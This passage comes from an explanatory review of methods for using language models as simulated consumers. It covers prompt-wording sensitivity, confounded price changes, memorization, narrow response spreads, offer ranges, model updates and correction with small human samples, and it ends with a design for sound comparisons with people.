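For each of 16 flight questions, Mohammadi tested all 2,048 combinations of the ten edits and the $150 price change, treating each edit as a separate contributor. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the questions. For the two Gemma 4 models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions.

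A second analysis divided the credit for each model's choice among the words of the prompt. Prices and travel times received a median of 9% to 38% of it, depending on the model. These shares are low partly because of the method, which measures them against a prompt in which underscores replace the words. Qwen's share rose from 19% to 65% when all the other words counted as one contributor. When one flight was at least as good on both price and time and better on one, every model gave it a probability above 0.9. The models could therefore read the prices, but their answers were much less reliable when they had to trade money against time, which is the comparison researchers use to estimate a valuation.

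Mohammadi also estimated how much each model values an hour. This involved fitting a straight line to the model's log-odds and then, as in the route-ranking study, dividing the time coefficient by the price coefficient. The table shows how the value of an hour changed across 64 combinations of six formatting edits, such as adding a space or replacing a comma with a semicolon.

| Model | Original format | Lowest | Highest |
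|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $52.33 | $59.85 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $54.88 | $85.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $48.50 | $54.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.97 | $55.19 |

Changing only the formatting, while keeping the same flights and words, shifted the price of an hour by $6 to $9 for three of the models and by more than $30 for Muse Glimmer.

The study reports a valuation only if the price coefficient is negative and at least twice its standard error in magnitude, and otherwise calls the valuation *undefined*. This guards against dividing by a price coefficient close to zero, which produced Gemini 3.1 Pro's absurdly high valuation of a hotel club. Every version of the flight question passed, but Muse Glimmer failed on 185 of the 2,048 versions of the smartphone question. More studies should adopt a rule like this, although it catches only one kind of failure, and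 valuations as different as $54.88 and $85.52 can both pass.

Wording can even reverse a finding. In the original question, saying that the cheaper flight costs "only" $200 made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose it. But across 1,024 versions of the question, adding "only" raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A researcher could therefore pick a wording that gives the desired result, perhaps without meaning to, which Mohammadi calls *prompt hacking*. Researchers can avoid this by writing down several equivalent wordings before seeing any answers and reporting the results for all of them.

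People also respond to wording, but no person would react to an invisible character. Nobody has tested which of Mohammadi's other edits affect people.

### What else changes when the price changes

When a store raises only the price of a soda, the shoppers and the rival brand's price stay the same, but when a prompt raises the price, a model may also change what it assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this by asking GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details for 40 grocery products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price. At higher prices, the model also gave higher prices for the competing product and the shopper's last purchase, and a later expiration date.

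One argument is that a prompt stating only the current price is ambiguous. It could mean "what would this customer do if someone set the price to $4?" or "what does a customer who happens to find it at $4 do?" An experiment is meant to answer the first question. Models learn mostly from records of the second situation, in which a high price often means that the store charges more for everything.

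An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a shopper's probability of buying a soda depends on how its price compares with a rival's:

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − (price − rival price)))

| Price of the soda | Rival stays at $3 | Model assumes the rival's price moves by 75 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 88% | 78% |
| $3 | 73% | 73% |
| $4 | 50% | 68% |

The simulated shopper has the same tastes in both columns, but the second demand curve is much flatter. A researcher who knew only the soda's price would estimate a price coefficient of −0.25 instead of −1. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so every estimate would be four times too high.

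Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini and 1,000 Americans whether they would buy the same products at the same range of prices. As the price rose, the share of people who said yes fell steadily. The share of yes answers from GPT-4o mini rose at first and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. One reason may be that a very low price looks suspicious. When Kong and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-4o, the model often treated a price of zero as a mistake in its written reasoning.

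Specifying more details can help, but it can also cause other problems. Giving the simulated shoppers ages, incomes and other traits improved the demand curves but didn't fully correct them. When Gui and Toubia also stated a fixed price for a rival to Coca-Cola, the shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't all compare prices so strictly, and mentioning the rival's price probably led the simulated ones to give it too much weight. In another test, the researchers described each shopper with up to 30 traits. The error shrank as they added the first few traits, then grew as they added more.

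They prefer to tell the model about the experiment, which they call *unblinding*. Their prompt states that the researchers draw the price at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behavior instead of as the customer, so unblinding may not account for all of the improvement. Kong and colleagues provide some evidence that unblinding itself helps. They kept GPT-4o in the role of a participant and got a falling demand curve just by adding a description of the experiment. But a model told that the price is being tested may simply reproduce the falling curve from economics textbooks.

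Unblinding also leaves a large error. GPT-4o mini's predicted purchase rate was off by an average of 53 percentage points with the original prompt and 40 with the unblinded one. Fine-tuning on human answers about other kinds of product reduced the error to 13 points, or 11 when the fine-tuning used unblinded prompts.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, extend the argument from prices to any change in a prompt, and offer a way to detect the problem. They ask simulated people about traits that the experiment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers between conditions:

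distance = ½ × sum over answers of |share in condition 1 − share in condition 2|

If 60% of the shoppers who see a low price are citizens, compared with 40% of those who see a high price, the distance between the two groups is 0.2. It should be zero apart from sampling noise, so the two prices were in effect shown to different people. Lin and colleagues found this drift in models from several companies. Specifying general traits such as region, income and education sometimes increased the drift, while specifying details closely related to the experiment usually reduced it.

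This advice doesn't contradict the finding that too many details hurt, because Lin and colleagues checked whether the simulated people stayed the same, while Gui and Toubia checked whether they behaved like real ones. A detailed description could keep a simulated shopper the same and also make the shopper unrealistic.

The same inference can be useful for an assistant. A very cheap hotel room may well have something wrong with it, and a good assistant should consider that. But when an assistant considers this, its choices do not show what it would pay for the room's listed features alone.

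### Has the model seen the answer?

A model may match people because its training data described the experiment. Kong and colleagues argue that this does not explain their results. GPT-4o failed to reproduce the results of the waiting experiment with a basic prompt, and succeeded only when they described the experiment and guided its reasoning. A model that had memorized the results should have succeeded both times.

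This rules out the simplest kind of memorization, but a fuller description could also help a model recall the study. The guidance is another problem, because the team's method lets researchers base it on the original study's explanation of why people behave as they do. If a model reproduces the result by following such guidance, this confirms that the explanation implies the result but gives little evidence about whether the model would behave like people without the guidance.

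The safest test is to compare the model's answers with human results that are still unpublished when it answers, as in the life-story experiment. Researchers can also change the amounts, products and story of a famous experiment while keeping its structure. If the model's answers then stop matching people's, the earlier match probably came from memory.

### The right average, the wrong spread

Suppose five customers would pay at most $4, $8, $12, $16 and $20 for a meal, and a model simulating each of them answers $12 every time. The model's average is correct. But at a price of $10, three of the customers would buy the meal, while the model predicts that all five would. At $14, two would buy it, while the model predicts that none would. A restaurant relying on the model would expect all five to buy at $12, when only three would.

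*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a 2025 study of models and people in operations-management experiments, shows that comparison is difficult when a model's answers vary too little. In one version of Kong and colleagues' waiting experiment, GPT-4o stopped buying altogether once the wait passed a certain length, while people stopped gradually. With so little variation in the model's answers, the researchers could not estimate the effect they were looking for.

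Too little variety in simulated responses can also make effects look too large, since everyone in a simulation may respond to a change that moves only some real people. Gui and Toubia cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues that used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large.

Raising the sampling temperature does not solve this. It makes each simulated customer less consistent, so one who would pay $12 might sometimes refuse at $10, but it does not create one customer who would pay $4 and another who would pay $20. Giving the model different personas can help, though Brand and colleagues' model got the differences between income groups badly wrong. Researchers who need the spread of valuations should compare it directly with people's, rather than assume that an accurate average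 means an accurate spread.

### The limits of the offers

The amounts used in a question also limit the valuations it can measure. He et al. could not measure any value above $25, and GPT-4o's value of travel time rose almost in step with the toll prices it was given. Mohammadi's estimates may have a similar problem. Each question used just two prices and two levels of one other feature, and the estimates are close to the ratio between the difference in price and the difference in that feature.

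| | Ratio of the gaps in the question | Estimates for the four models |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of flight time | $150 / 3 hours = $50 | $51 to $61 |
| A mile closer to the city | $90 / 6 miles = $15 | $12 to $17 |
| A gigabyte of phone storage | $300 / 384 GB = $0.78 | $0.68 to $0.98 |

*Estimates for the original wording of each question.*

A model that gave equal weight to "cheaper" and "faster", whatever the amounts, would produce exactly $50 an hour. Mohammadi notes that the design does not force this result, because a model that gave more weight to price would produce a lower figure. But that lower figure can also be misleading. Suppose a model always picked the cheaper flight, used travel time only to break ties, and was equally decisive in both cases. The same calculation would give $25 an hour, though the model would never pay more for a faster flight. When the prompt described a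 budget-conscious consumer, the estimates for the two Gemma models were $25.33 and $24.83.

Repeating the questions with a $300 price gap would help show whether the model is really valuing time. If it is, the value of an hour should stay near $50. If the value doubled, the model would be responding to which flight is cheaper and not to how much cheaper it is. People may do some of this too, so they should get both versions. The range of offers should also extend until nearly all answers are the same, and any switching point beyond the range should be reported as "$25 or more", not $25.

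### Models that change without notice

A company can update a model without changing its name, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed which row of a store page the model preferred. Gui and Toubia used a dated version of GPT-4o mini for their main simulations so that every answer came from the same model, but OpenAI can still withdraw that version. A model tested last year may no longer be available, whereas most people surveyed then are still alive.

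Open models offer better protection against later changes, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact file. Mohammadi chose them partly for this reason and partly because researchers can see the probability of each answer. But many people use closed assistants, and results for open models may not apply to those assistants. A study could include both kinds and repeat a few of its questions on the closed models every month to check whether the answers have changed.

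### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Researchers who want to learn about people can also accept that the model is wrong and measure how wrong it is. *Large Language Models for Market Research* describes one method, which starts by asking a small group of people and a model the same questions.

Suppose 100 people and a model each decide whether to buy a product. The model chooses to buy in 80 cases, and 56 of those 80 people buy. It declines in the other 20 cases, and 6 of those people buy. So 62% of people buy, compared with 80% for the model. The researcher then collects 900 more answers from the model alone, of which 80% are again to buy. Simply pooling everything gives

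(62 + 720) / 1,000 = 78%

which is worse than the 62% from the people alone, and adding more of the model's answers would only push it closer to 80%.

The correction uses the small sample to learn what the model's answers mean. A "buy" from the model means a 70% chance that a person buys, and a refusal means a 30% chance. Applying these chances to the 900 extra answers gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. In a real choice experiment, the correction also takes the product's features into account:

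1. With the small sample, estimate the probability of each human choice, given the features and the model's choice.
2. Replace each of the model's other answers with these probabilities.
3. Fit an ordinary logit model to the result.

The researchers tested the method on a survey about COVID-19 vaccines that differed in effectiveness, side effects and who endorsed them. The method reduced the human data needed by 24.9% to 79.8%. Pooling simulated answers with human ones did not reduce it, and with most of the models, adding more simulated answers to 50 human ones increased the error. The method also did better than the alternatives on a second dataset, about sports cars.

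The savings are surprising because GPT-4o barely beat guessing when predicting the choices. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) reports this result for the same vaccine survey of 1,971 people. The model received only the vaccines' features, with no information about the person, so its answers could not reveal that person's tastes. They can still roughly summarize how attractive the features are, and the method helps when correcting that summary takes less data than estimating people's preferences from scratch.

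The correction relies on accurate human answers, so if people overstate what they would pay, the corrected figures will be too high. It also requires the small sample and the extra questions to come from the same population and involve the same kind of choice. A correction learned from vaccines in 2020 may not hold for vaccines today, and is even less likely to hold for laptops. Nor does the correction predict how an assistant will behave when it shops on its own.

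### What a sound comparison would look like

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant values an hour of travel as much as its users do. They could recruit a few hundred travelers and ask each to choose between routes that differ in price and time, with a chance that they would actually have to take one of the routes they chose. Some travelers would answer the same questions again a month later, to show how consistent each person's choices are.

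The model would get the same routes, in the same currency and year, with the options in both orders, and the same comprehension questions. Such checks are routine in human experiments, but Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments with language models and found that nearly all left them out. The checks should come before anyone estimates the model's value of time, and they should catch a model that would turn down €1,000 for a wait of zero minutes.

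Before collecting any answers, the researchers would write perhaps twenty versions of the question and count each version as one observation. They would ask simulated travelers about a trait that the ticket price can't affect, and repeat some questions with all the prices doubled. They would publish the model's exact version, the date of each answer and the full spread of valuations, including any that were undefined.

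Existing studies each do part of this. Abdel Haq and colleagues had a large matched sample, Gui and Toubia also published their plan for the human survey in advance, and Mohammadi tested thousands of wordings but didn't include human participants.

Researchers should decide beforehand how close a model's valuation must be to people's to count as a match. One reasonable standard is how much two groups of people differ on the same test. If travelers in one state value an hour at $14 and travelers in another value it at $22, a model that values it at $18 has not been shown to differ from people, even if it gives that answer every time.
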